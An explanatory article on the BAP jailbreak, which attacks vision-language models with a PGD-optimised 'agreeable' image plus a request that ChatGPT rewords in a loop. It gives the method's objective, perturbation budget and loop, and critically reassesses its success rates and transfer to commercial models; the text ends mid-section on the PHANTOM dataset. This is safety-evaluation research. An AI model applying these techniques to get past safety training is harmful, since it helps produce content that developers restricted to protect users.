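# Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt (BAP): an image-and-text jailbreak of vision-language models

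## What is BAP, and how does it work?

The Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt (BAP) is a jailbreak, an input built to make a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. It targets vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text together and answer in text. BAP combines an image whose pixels the attacker has altered by computation with a request that a second language model has reworded. Zonghao Ying and six co-authors described the attack in a preprint, *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, posted on 6 June 2024 and revised on 1 July. The journal version, by Ying, Liu and colleagues (2025), appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, volume 20, pages 7153 to 7165.

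The authors present BAP as red-teaming, attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Other researchers still use it that way. For example, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) chose BAP as one of the five methods for *PHANTOM*, a dataset of ready-made attacks on VLMs.

### From pixels to an answer

Open VLMs of the kind targeted by BAP have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, roughly one per patch. A connector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, processing the converted picture as if it were extra text in its input.

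In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the encoder is a network called CLIP, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes its role as tokenizing images. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two other open models attacked in the BAP paper, both use a different connector, the Q-Former, and a language model called Vicuna. Newer models follow the same general design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has an encoder, followed by a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, and then a language model.

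A vision-language model computes its answer from an image's pixels using arithmetic, so someone with the model's weights can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of a given output. The first half of BAP depends on the result of this calculation, called the gradient.

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests after its first round of training, which only teaches it to continue text. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, name the two methods that developers mostly used at the time to teach models how to behave. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with the expected answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model that imitates human preferences scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring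 answers more likely.

Adding vision to a language model can weaken its habit of refusing harmful requests. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that developers commonly freeze the image encoder and train the connector and the language model on image tasks without attention to safety, and that this often weakens refusals the language model had already learned. An attacker who uses an image may therefore meet less resistance.

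### Adversarial perturbations and PGD

An adversarial perturbation is a computed change to an image's pixels that alters a model's behaviour. The idea comes from image classification. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network mislabel a picture. To study this precisely they gave the attacker a fixed allowance, the perturbation budget ε: no single pixel value may move by more than ε. Their main tool for finding a damaging change inside that allowance was projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. It repeats one update:

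xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The gradient ∇L has one number for each pixel value, and the sign of that number gives the direction to move the value. The step size α sets how far the value moves. Finally, the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

BAP's budget, the most the attacker may change any pixel value, is 32/255. Colour images usually store each pixel as three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, and the attacker may shift each by up to 32 levels. A value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 88 to 152, and a value of 240 anywhere from 208 to 255. Ying and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with a step size of 1, presumably one level on this scale. At that rate, a value that the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction reaches its limit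 within 32 steps. The budget is an eighth of the full scale and twice what Qi and colleagues used in their best-known example, so a viewer may notice the change.

Because PGD needs gradients, it works only in a white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, so they must either use a method that doesn't need gradients or build the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

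### The attacks that BAP answered

Qi and colleagues had already used PGD to bypass safety training. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and ran 5,000 steps to find an image that made a VLM as likely as possible to produce them. When they paired the image with other harmful instructions, they were surprised that it also got the model to comply on subjects unrelated to the 66 sentences. They saw this in MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Their explanation draws on prompt tuning, a technique in which optimising an input can achieve much of the effect of retraining the model. On this view, the image acts like a few examples of a misbehaving model, and the model generalises from them.

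A second line of attack needed no gradients. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, had noticed that LLaVA-1.5 tended to refuse a harmful question beside an unrelated picture but answer it beside a picture of its subject. Their method extracts the key phrase from the question, has the image generator Stable Diffusion draw it, and prints the phrase as readable text underneath, which makes it a typographic attack. It then rewrites the question to refer to the picture instead of naming the subject. The resulting test set has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, and the BAP experiments later used it under the name SafetyBench. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the combined image raised the average attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks, from 41% to 72%. The generated picture without the printed phrase reached only 45%, so nearly all of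 the gain depended on the words in the image.

Ying and colleagues found two faults with this earlier work. First, a VLM uses both the picture and the text to produce an answer, so if an attacker changes only the picture, the harmful request remains in plain words and can still trigger a refusal. Second, an image made for one topic works badly on others, because the mismatch between picture and question confuses the model. When they followed Qi and colleagues' method to build an image for hate speech and paired it with a request about malware, the model replied with hate speech, which was harmful but did not answer the request.

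Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) provide independent support for the second complaint in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*. They also found that an image optimised on derogatory sentences made answers more toxic but made the model follow the instruction less closely. The image still raised the success rate on 100 instructions from 37% to 64% in their test, so an image of this kind does work on other topics, though less reliably than its inventors suggest. Part of the disagreement is probably about whether to count an answer that is toxic but doesn't address the instruction. The first complaint fits Qi's attack well but Liu's only loosely, since Liu's method already rewrites the question.

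### Stage one: an image that favours agreement

BAP's remedy for topic-bound images is to build one with no topic. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph (the authors used a giant panda) and a short list of sentences that express willingness or discourage a negative reply. None of them concerns a harmful subject. With the text input left empty, PGD adjusts the photograph so that the VLM becomes more likely to output those sentences. As a formula, the attacker looks for the image x′ that will

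maximise Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x′, ∅), for i = 1 to m, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The original photograph is x and the altered one is x′. The m sentences on the list are y₁ to yₘ, and ∅ is the empty text. The probability that the VLM produces sentence yᵢ when it receives the altered photograph and no text is p(yᵢ | x′, ∅). The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the upper limit on that change.

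A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so logarithms are used to turn them into sums that a computer can handle. Logarithms also spread the optimization across the sentences in the list. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, its value when the probability is 1, so once the model is nearly certain to produce a sentence, improving that sentence further adds little to the total, and the remaining gains must come from the others.

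Apart from notation, this is the objective that Qi and colleagues used, but BAP replaces their list of derogatory sentences with agreeable ones. In February 2024, in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) had already optimised an image to make a VLM open its answers by agreeing. Images trained on 25 harmful requests also worked on 300 requests not used in training. Their objective included the training requests, each with its own agreeing reply, whereas the objective in BAP's first stage includes no requests. This makes BAP's image query-agnostic, meaning that the attacker can pair it with any request.

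The attacker needs the image to work alongside a harmful request, but PGD optimises it without one, so nothing in the formula guarantees that it will. The abstract of the 2024 preprint claims that the image produces positive responses to "any harmful queries", but the journal abstract omits "any".

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests why a willingness to agree matters so much. The study, which appeared in the same month as BAP, compared text-only models before and after safety training. Their predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request and were much alike after that.

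Two experiments support this. When researchers forced a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, without safety training to begin its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to as low as 2%. When they gave safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate rose with the number of tokens, from near zero to over 50%. The likely cause is how the models are trained. People who write example answers don't start by helping with a harmful request and then refuse, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

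A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the opening of a response can affect the rate of harmful output. Suppose that a VLM, given a harmful request and an ordinary photograph, opens with a refusal 97% of the time and agreeably 3% of the time. It goes on to produce harmful content in 1% of cases after a refusing opening and in 70% of cases after an agreeable one, so it produces harmful content about 3% of the time overall (0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.70). If an altered photograph raises the share of agreeable openings to 60% without changing how the model behaves after each kind of opening, the total rises to about 42% (0.40 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.70).

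The measurements come from tests of Llama 2 and Google's open model Gemma without images, so applying them to BAP is an inference, though a reasonable one because the part of a VLM that writes its answer is the same sort of language model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this shallowness as a known property of current language models, but it relies on the 2024 study rather than establishing the point independently.

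### Stage two: rewording the request

Once the image is ready, the attacker leaves it alone and works on the text. The second stage is a loop. The VLM receives the altered image with the current wording of the request, and a judge, here a language model, rates the answer 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it does not. After a 0, a helper model (ChatGPT in the authors' experiments) receives the original aim, the wording that failed and the VLM's answer. It reasons step by step about what went wrong, a technique known as chain-of-thought, and proposes a new wording. In symbols, if q is the original aim, tₖ the wording in round k and rₖ the answer to it, then

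tₖ₊₁ = M(q, tₖ, rₖ) whenever J(rₖ, q) = 0

where M is the helper model and J is the judge. The loop ends at the first success or after five rounds, and the authors count anything that succeeds later as a failure. They settled on five because success rates barely rose beyond it.

Gallivanone and colleagues classify BAP as a single-turn attack. BAP uses the failed rounds to prepare the input, and the finished jailbreak is one image with one piece of text.

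The attacker does not simply run PGD on the words as well, because text comes in separate units. A pixel value of 120 can become 121, and the gradient predicts the effect of that change fairly well. Words can't be changed in such small steps. A gradient can give a promising direction, but following it usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to search by trying actual replacements and checking the results.

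Text is harder to search than images, even though it offers far fewer options. Qi and colleagues calculated that a 224 by 224 pixel image, which takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, can have about 10^362,507 forms, while 32 tokens of text drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary can have at most 10^128. Images are easier to search because the gradient gives a way to improve at almost every point. When they ran a text version of their image attack for the same number of steps, it took roughly 12 times as much computation.

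BAP's second stage needs only the VLM's answers, not its gradients, so the attacker could run it against a model whose weights are secret. Only creating the adversarial image requires white-box access.

### How joint is the optimisation?

BAP optimises the image first and the text second, with a different objective for each. The BAP paper describes this as optimising the two inputs "cohesively", and Ye and colleagues place the attack among methods that work by "jointly perturbing both visual and textual inputs". In the strict sense, however, joint optimisation would adjust image and text against a shared objective, so that each could adapt to the other. BAP's first stage optimises the image without using the request. The second stage adapts the wording to the finished image, but only indirectly, through the VLM's answers, and the attacker does not go back to improve the image if a request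 fails five times. This lets the attacker run the 3,000 gradient steps once and reuse the image for every later request, but a better pairing of image and text may exist that this procedure cannot find.

Wang and colleagues' Universal Master Key, which appeared in May 2024, shortly before BAP, does update both inputs together. It begins much like Qi's attack, by optimising an image on the same 66 derogatory sentences with no text input. In the second phase, it adds a 20-token suffix, which the attacker can append to any request, and adjusts the image and suffix together to make the VLM begin its replies to a sample of harmful requests by agreeing. PGD updates the image. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, roughly the closest equivalent to PGD for text, updates the suffix by using the gradient to shortlist token replacements and then running the model to test them. On MiniGPT-4, the full attack succeeded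 on 96% of 100 test instructions. A version that kept both phases but altered only the image succeeded on 89%, so the suffix helped, but most of the success came from the image.

BAP was not the first attack to use both image and text. Wang and colleagues believed their own attack was the first to target the two together. Ying and colleagues do not cite it in their BAP preprint, which is unsurprising given the dates. They fairly describe existing attacks as "predominantly" focused on the image, but Wang's attack and Liu's reworded question are exceptions. Ye and colleagues list another, Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs an adversarial image with a generic, harmless-looking instruction.

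BAP differs from the Master Key mainly in the text it produces. The Master Key adds the same near-gibberish suffix to every request. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why their attack transfers poorly, since a string of tokens tuned to one model's internals has little effect on another. BAP's prompts stay in ordinary language, which any VLM can parse, but the attacker has to rerun the rewording loop for each new request.

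## How well did BAP work on the models it was built against?

*Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024) reports white-box results for the versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP with about 7 billion parameters. All three open models generate text with the language model Vicuna, so the experiments tested one language model with three ways of attaching images. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among models built on different language models would be.

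Vicuna was also weakly protected. Qi and colleagues note that its developers instruction-tuned it on conversations collected from ChatGPT, whereas Meta also trained the chat version of Llama 2 with human feedback. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, larger versions of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP produced toxic text about 34% of the time without any attack, compared with 9% for a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) later reported an ASR of 18.5% for a LLaVA model before any attack, and 2 to 3% for the other models.

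Ying and colleagues took their requests from the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench and added deduplicated items from AdvBench, a set of 521 harmful instructions for testing text-only models. They do not report the size of the merged set. ChatGPT judged the answers, which were then checked by three volunteers who knew the original request and its scenario but not the altered image or the reworded text. Ying and colleagues say this manual check confirmed the automatic results, but they give no rate of agreement.

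### What counted as a success

The judge's criteria for a jailbreak depended on the scenario. For illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violation, an answer counted if it contained illegal or unethical content. For political lobbying and government decisions, any engagement with politics counted. For legal, financial and health advice, an answer counted if it left out a disclaimer or a risk warning.

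By these criteria, the three models failed on 80 to 92% of requests in the five political and advice scenarios before any attack. Answering a question about savings without a warning would have counted as a failure. Ying and colleagues interpret the high rates as a sign of weak safety measures. Liu and colleagues, who designed the test set and had GPT-4 generate its questions, similarly suspected that Vicuna lacked safety training on these topics, but they also say that the key phrases in the advice questions are typically not harmful.

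In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation for rates like these. They examined a different set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Without any attack, models had complied with 31 to 52% of them, and with over 80% in some categories. Many of the prompts turned out to be harmless. They judged that only one of ten political prompts clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. The political and advice scenarios in MM-SafetyBench show the same pattern, though their analysis did not cover that benchmark. If a jailbreak means getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, most successes in these five scenarios probably aren't jailbreaks.

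### The results with and without the easy scenarios

BAP raised the average ASR from 37.41% to 68.17% on MiniGPT-4, from 42.82% to 79.48% on LLaVA and from 37.99% to 67.52% on InstructBLIP. Each average weights the 13 scenarios equally, so the five easy ones make up more than a third of it. BAP had almost no room to improve on those five and added only 2 to 4 percentage points.

The table below shows averages for only the other eight scenarios, which the BAP paper does not report. The two earlier attacks need images made for each scenario, and their columns use images made by Ying and colleagues.

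| Average ASR over eight scenarios (%) | No attack | Qi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.2 | 44.2 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 6.3 | 30.4 | 45.6 | 53.0 |

BAP's success rates are lower when only the actually harmful requests are counted, but it raised those rates by 47 to 58 percentage points, compared with 30 to 37 over all 13 scenarios. Without an attack, the models mostly refused the harmful requests or gave harmless answers, while BAP got harmful content for more than half of them.

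### The 29-point lead

The abstracts of the preprint and the journal version both give BAP's average lead over other methods as 29.03 points. The preprint does not show the calculation, but readers can reconstruct it from the tables. For each model, the tables have six columns of results for the two earlier attacks. Two columns are for attacks using images made for each scenario. For the other four, Ying and colleagues made the images for one scenario, either illegal activity or hate speech, and used them for all 13 scenarios.

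Subtracting the mean of all six columns from BAP's average, and averaging the result over the three models, gives a lead of 29.3 points. The difference from 29.03 seems to come from an error in the tables, which list the average for Liu's attack on LLaVA as 69.21%, although the 13 rates in that column average 73.45%. Correcting that average gives a lead of exactly 29.03, so that figure almost certainly comes from pooling all six columns.

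BAP led Liu's attack by a mean of 11.4 points and Qi's by 18.4 in the published averages, with both earlier attacks used as their inventors designed them. Correcting the LLaVA average reduces the lead over Liu's attack to 10.0 points. The easy scenarios narrow the average leads. On the other eight, BAP led Liu's attack by 18.2 points and Qi's by 29.5.

Pooling is especially unfair to Liu's attack, which works by showing the model a picture of the question's subject. On LLaVA, pairing legal questions with pictures made for illegal activity, which an attacker would have no reason to do, cut the success rate from 82% with no attack to 52%.

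The same test is fairer to Qi's attack, because its inventors do present one image as working across topics, but the evidence conflicts. Qi and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 with the same perturbation budget as BAP. They reported that their image raised the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 87% for violence and crime and from 49% to 74% for disinformation, although they had optimised it on neither topic. Ying and colleagues used the smaller MiniGPT-4 and found that, with an image optimised for hate speech, the rate for illegal activity was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% without an attack. The two teams used different requests, and Qi and colleagues inspected ten answers to each instruction by hand.

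In *BlueSuffix*, a 2024 paper on defences, a third team (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues) measured a 47.5% success rate for Qi's attack on MiniGPT-4, using Qi's instructions and GPT-4o as the judge. They give no rate for the same instructions without the attack, so their result does not settle the disagreement.

BAP's advantage also varied widely between scenarios. It was largest for economic harm, where BAP reached 44 to 55% and Liu's attack 6 to 19%. Ying and colleagues suggest this is because the subject is too abstract to draw. Liu's attack did better for illegal activity on InstructBLIP, with 66.53% against BAP's 50.79%, and slightly better for pornography on LLaVA. In the five easy scenarios, Liu's attack beat BAP in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and scenario.

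Ying and colleagues seem to have reproduced Liu's attack faithfully for the comparison. Once the error in the table is corrected, their LLaVA results for that attack are within two points of the average its inventors published.

### How much did each half contribute?

Ying and colleagues tested BAP with parts removed, mostly on MiniGPT-4 and in three scenarios: illegal activity, physical harm and legal opinion. Legal opinion is a poor choice for testing what each part contributes, because MiniGPT-4 already failed on 83% of legal requests without an attack and BAP raised that only to 89%.

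Keeping the altered image but sending the original request instead of the reworded one cut the ASR by up to 49.5 points. The paper's text does not specify which scenario had the largest drop, but if it was illegal activity on MiniGPT-4, where the full attack reached 59%, the altered image with the original request would have succeeded about 10% of the time. Rewording with simple synonyms helped somewhat but unreliably. Giving the helper model fuller instructions also helped, and having it reason step by step about the failure worked best. The first rewording produced most of the gain.

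The image's contribution is harder to measure. Replacing the altered panda with the original photograph lowered the ASR, but the authors say only that the effect "cannot be ignored" and give no figure for it in the text. In a smaller test, they wrote ten requests for each of two kinds of illegal behaviour and tried several kinds of image. The altered image worked best, and blank, noisy and unaltered panda images did poorly. But for one of the two behaviours, an ordinary picture of the subject reached an ASR of 50% without any gradient calculation. Ten requests are too few to rank images precisely, but the result suggests that an ordinary picture can achieve part of the altered image's effect with less computation.

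BAP's success also depended on the sentences used to optimise the image. When Ying and colleagues replaced them with longer material adapted from jailbreaks of text-only models, BAP became less effective. They think PGD struggled to make the model produce such complicated text. They also adapted the procedure to a harmless task, using sentences about other animals to make the models misdescribe the panda, and succeeded more than 85% of the time. This suggests that an altered image can steer these models, though the text was optimised in that experiment as well.

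Later results on Vicuna without any image also suggest that BAP's success came mostly from its wording. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight text attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with 50 AdvBench requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. When a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was, the unchanged requests succeeded 24% of the time. By the same scoring, an attack that sent five persuasive paraphrases of each request and kept the best result succeeded on all 50, although a separate classifier counted only nine successes. Adding vision to a language model can change how it responds, so neither count applies directly to MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP. Still, a full test of BAP's image would need to measure how much the image adds to rewording this strong.

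### Five tries and a shared judge

BAP had up to five rewordings in which to succeed. Ying and colleagues report no repeated tries for the earlier attacks or for the unattacked models, all of which ran at default settings that let answers vary from one attempt to the next. More tries raise a success rate even if the attack is no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

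1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Chouldechova and colleagues show how large this effect can be. In one published comparison, an attack with an ASR of 89% could succeed with any of 392 answers per request, while an attack with an ASR of 31% got only one answer. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. When they sent unaltered requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers highly random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

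Five tries per request cannot alone explain BAP's results, although on LLaVA they might explain a good part of them. If every request in the eight harder scenarios had the same chance of success as the unattacked average, sending each one five times would succeed for about 24% of requests on MiniGPT-4, 28% on InstructBLIP and 56% on LLaVA. Real requests differ in difficulty, which would lower all three figures. BAP reached 53%, 53% and 73%. Its lead over Liu's attack is less certain, because Liu's attack might also have improved with five tries.

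The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 text attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1, one attack led another 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed it 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts on Vicuna, an attack that had led by 32 points fell 50 points behind.

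A separate problem is that ChatGPT both reworded the requests and judged whether each rewording had worked, and the reported ASR rests on the same verdicts. If it wrongly passes some kinds of answer, such as those that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful, the loop will stop at one and count it as a success. Repeated attempts make such an error more likely. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of harmless answers would pass at least one of five such answers about 23% of the time, if its errors were independent. The volunteers' check should have caught some of these errors, but without an agreement rate there is no way to tell how many. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final score from the one that guides the attack, and they acknowledge that two of their own attacks did not do this.

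### A second measurement

Zhao and colleagues ran BAP on the same three models and MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without any defence, BAP succeeded on 61.02% of requests on LLaVA, 62.26% on MiniGPT-4 and 58.48% on InstructBLIP, which are 18, 6 and 9 points below the original rates. The results show that the attack also works when another group runs it, but not why it succeeded less often. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge, did not add AdvBench items, and describe a single distinction between harmful and benign answers, which may have been stricter on advice without a disclaimer.

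The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data. Of these attempts, 96.0% succeeded when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% did when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English.

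A judge can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example, two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, one model appears to have an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. This is a reason not to read much into the order of BAP's targets. LLaVA was the most vulnerable by 11 points in the original results, but MiniGPT-4 was slightly ahead of it in Zhao and colleagues' test.

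Comparing rates within one study avoids some of these difficulties. Zhao and colleagues also tested the three models on RedTeam-2K, a different set of harmful requests, first with the original text and an unaltered image and then with BAP. The ASR rose from 33.80% to 80.20% on LLaVA, from 29.15% to 82.20% on MiniGPT-4 and from 30.05% to 77.05% on InstructBLIP. These gains of 46 to 53 percentage points are close to those in the eight harder scenarios of the original experiments, and a different team measured them with a different judge. They are the best evidence that BAP greatly weakened refusals in these models, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the image and how much from the rewording and the extra tries.

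## Does BAP work on other models, including those of 2026?

Creating BAP's image requires a model's weights, so an attack on a commercial model depends on transfer from an open one. In *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, Ying and colleagues first tested transfer among their three open models, generating the attack on one and using it against the other two. BAP transferred fairly consistently, but success rates were low between LLaVA and the other two models. They suggest this is because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP connect images to the language model through a Q-Former, while LLaVA does not.

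Ying and colleagues then attacked four commercial models of the time: Google's Gemini, Zhipu's ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Request limits restricted them to 50 queries per model, from three scenarios (illegal activity, malware and physical harm). BAP sometimes succeeded, but its average success rate was 22.5 percentage points lower than in transfers between open models. They suspect that the companies had added safeguards, and also mention differences in architecture and training.

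The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the paper does not specify which scenarios the open-model average covers. If it covers all 13, it includes the five easy scenarios on politics and advice, and part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Fifty queries is also a small sample. If the true success rate were 50%, a test of that size could easily produce a rate anywhere from 36% to 64%.

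The abstract of the 2025 journal version lists GPT-4o and Gemini as examples of commercial targets, while the preprint's abstract lists Gemini and ChatGLM. OpenAI's GPT-4o was not among the preprint's targets. The journal abstract gives no success rate for GPT-4o or Gemini.

### Gemini 1.5 Flash

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024. They built BAP's image on each of the three open models and measured the ASR against Gemini on two sets of harmful requests, with no defence added.

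| Model used to build the image | ASR on MM-SafetyBench (%) | ASR on RedTeam-2K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.98 | 52.95 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 41.07 | 51.15 |
| InstructBLIP | 40.71 | 50.05 |

Only 3.25% of the original RedTeam-2K requests succeeded on Gemini when sent with unaltered images, compared with 50 to 53% for BAP. Extra tries cannot explain the difference. If every request had a 3.25% chance of success, five independent tries would succeed for only about 15% of requests. BAP therefore weakened the refusals of at least one commercial model.

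The rates barely depend on which model the attacker used to build the image. If the image mattered much, they would probably vary more, because transfer between LLaVA and the other two models was weak in the original experiments. The similar rates may owe more to the reworded text, which the attacks have in common.

Attacks that change only the image did much worse on Gemini. Zhao and colleagues also tried Qi's images on it with 40 harmful instructions. The image built on MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 10% of them, the InstructBLIP image on 5% and the LLaVA image on 2.5% (one instruction). Niu's image succeeded on 8% of 100 AdvBench requests. The gap is large, although the rates are not strictly comparable because BAP was tested on different requests.

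### Do adversarial images transfer at all?

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied this question most thoroughly, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built by combining different image encoders with different language models. They optimised each image to make a model comply with harmful requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored whether the answers were both harmful and useful.

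Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, within about 500 steps. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between very similar models. They optimised an image on one of four models that had identical starting weights and overlapping training data. On the other three, the image raised the share of answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Small differences in training could prevent transfer. For example, an image optimised on a model whose connector and language model had trained together did not transfer to a version whose connector had first trained alone. When the researchers optimised an image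 on eight models very similar to a target, it usually worked almost as well as a direct attack, but an attacker has no such models for a commercial target.

They suspect that so many image patterns can succeed that the optimiser can quickly find one that works on one model, or on eight, but not on others. The attack's failure to transfer between the two training methods also suggests that the connector matters a great deal.

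This may explain the pattern in BAP's original transfer tests. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use the same image encoder, which differs from LLaVA's, and both build on the pretrained Q-Former connector of an earlier model, BLIP-2. They are therefore more closely related than the architectural explanation alone suggests. In Schaeffer's experiments, attacks did not transfer just because models shared an encoder and a language model, but starting from the same connector may help.

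The study did not test BAP, since it paired its images with requests that had not been reworded. But some of the images were trained for much the same purpose as BAP's, because one of the training sets was AdvBench, in which every target answer opens by agreeing to the request. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible.

A more recent paper, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that a single image built on one open model works on other models and on requests not used to build it. On average, this attack succeeded substantially more often against black-box models than earlier gradient-based attacks, including those of Qi and Wang. The targets were six open models and three commercial ones that are among the smallest in their families: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite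 and Claude-3-haiku. If the result holds more widely, transferable images are possible, but it does not show that BAP produces them. Cui and colleagues agree that earlier gradient-based images transfer poorly.

### The image or the wording?

A simple control would show what the image contributes on a new model. The tester sends the target the same reworded requests twice, once with the altered image and once with the original photograph. If t* is the final wording, x′ the altered image and x the original, the image's contribution is

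ASR(x′, t*) − ASR(x, t*)

If the difference is close to zero, the wording accounts for all of the transfer. A third test, adding random noise of the same strength to the photograph, would show whether the computed pattern matters or any disturbance has the same effect.

The tester also needs new answers for both versions, because BAP's loop keeps a wording that worked once with the altered image, and some of those successes are luck. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) sent MiniGPT-4 a set of harmful requests with a fixed image, 40 times each. The number of successes per request ranged from 0 to 40. For one request, they estimated the success rate ten times from five answers each, and the estimates ranged from 0% to 80%. With 40 answers per estimate, they ranged from 37.5% to 60%.

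Niu and colleagues published an answer from LLaVA as evidence that their image transferred. As a control, Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image and got an almost identical answer, so the published answer is not good evidence of transfer.

Ying and colleagues compared the altered panda image with the original only on MiniGPT-4, so their results do not show what the altered image adds on a model it was not built for. The closest available test is a defence experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where cleaning only the image cut BAP's attack success rate on Gemini from about 41% to between 1% and 3%. Taken at face value, this means the image was essential, which contradicts the other evidence.

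Selection might account for much of the fall. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the rewording loop ran against Gemini itself. If it did, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 41% success rate after five tries would imply about a 10% chance per try. Resending the final wording would then succeed only about 10% of the time, even with the image unchanged. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the success rate on resending would probably be higher. Selection therefore seems too small an effect to explain the whole fall, and the image may have contributed.

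The weak transfer to LLaVA also suggests that the image may contribute. If the wording alone were responsible for BAP's transfer, requests reworded for MiniGPT-4 should have succeeded fairly often on LLaVA, which was the easiest of the three open models to jailbreak directly. Still, the near-identical rates on Gemini, the poor results of image-only attacks and Schaeffer's experiments make it more likely that the wording accounts for most of the transfer.

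### PHANTOM and the models of 2026

The largest test of BAP on recent models comes from PHANTOM, a dataset that Gallivanone and colleagues released in June 2026. It contains 47,524 ready-made attacks, of which 13,070 use BAP. The team generated them on six open models: DeepSeek-VL2, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL and three versions of Qwen. For each of the five attack methods, they chose 1,100 attacks, 20 for each of 55 kinds of harm, and sent the same set to every model.

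Two of the methods, BAP and IDEATOR, keep the harmful request mainly in the text. IDEATOR uses a language model to write the request and an image generator to draw a related picture. The other three are typographic attacks. Multi-Modal Linkage (MML) disguises the request as text in the image, FC Attack presents it as a flowchart, and CS-DJ splits it across several pictures.

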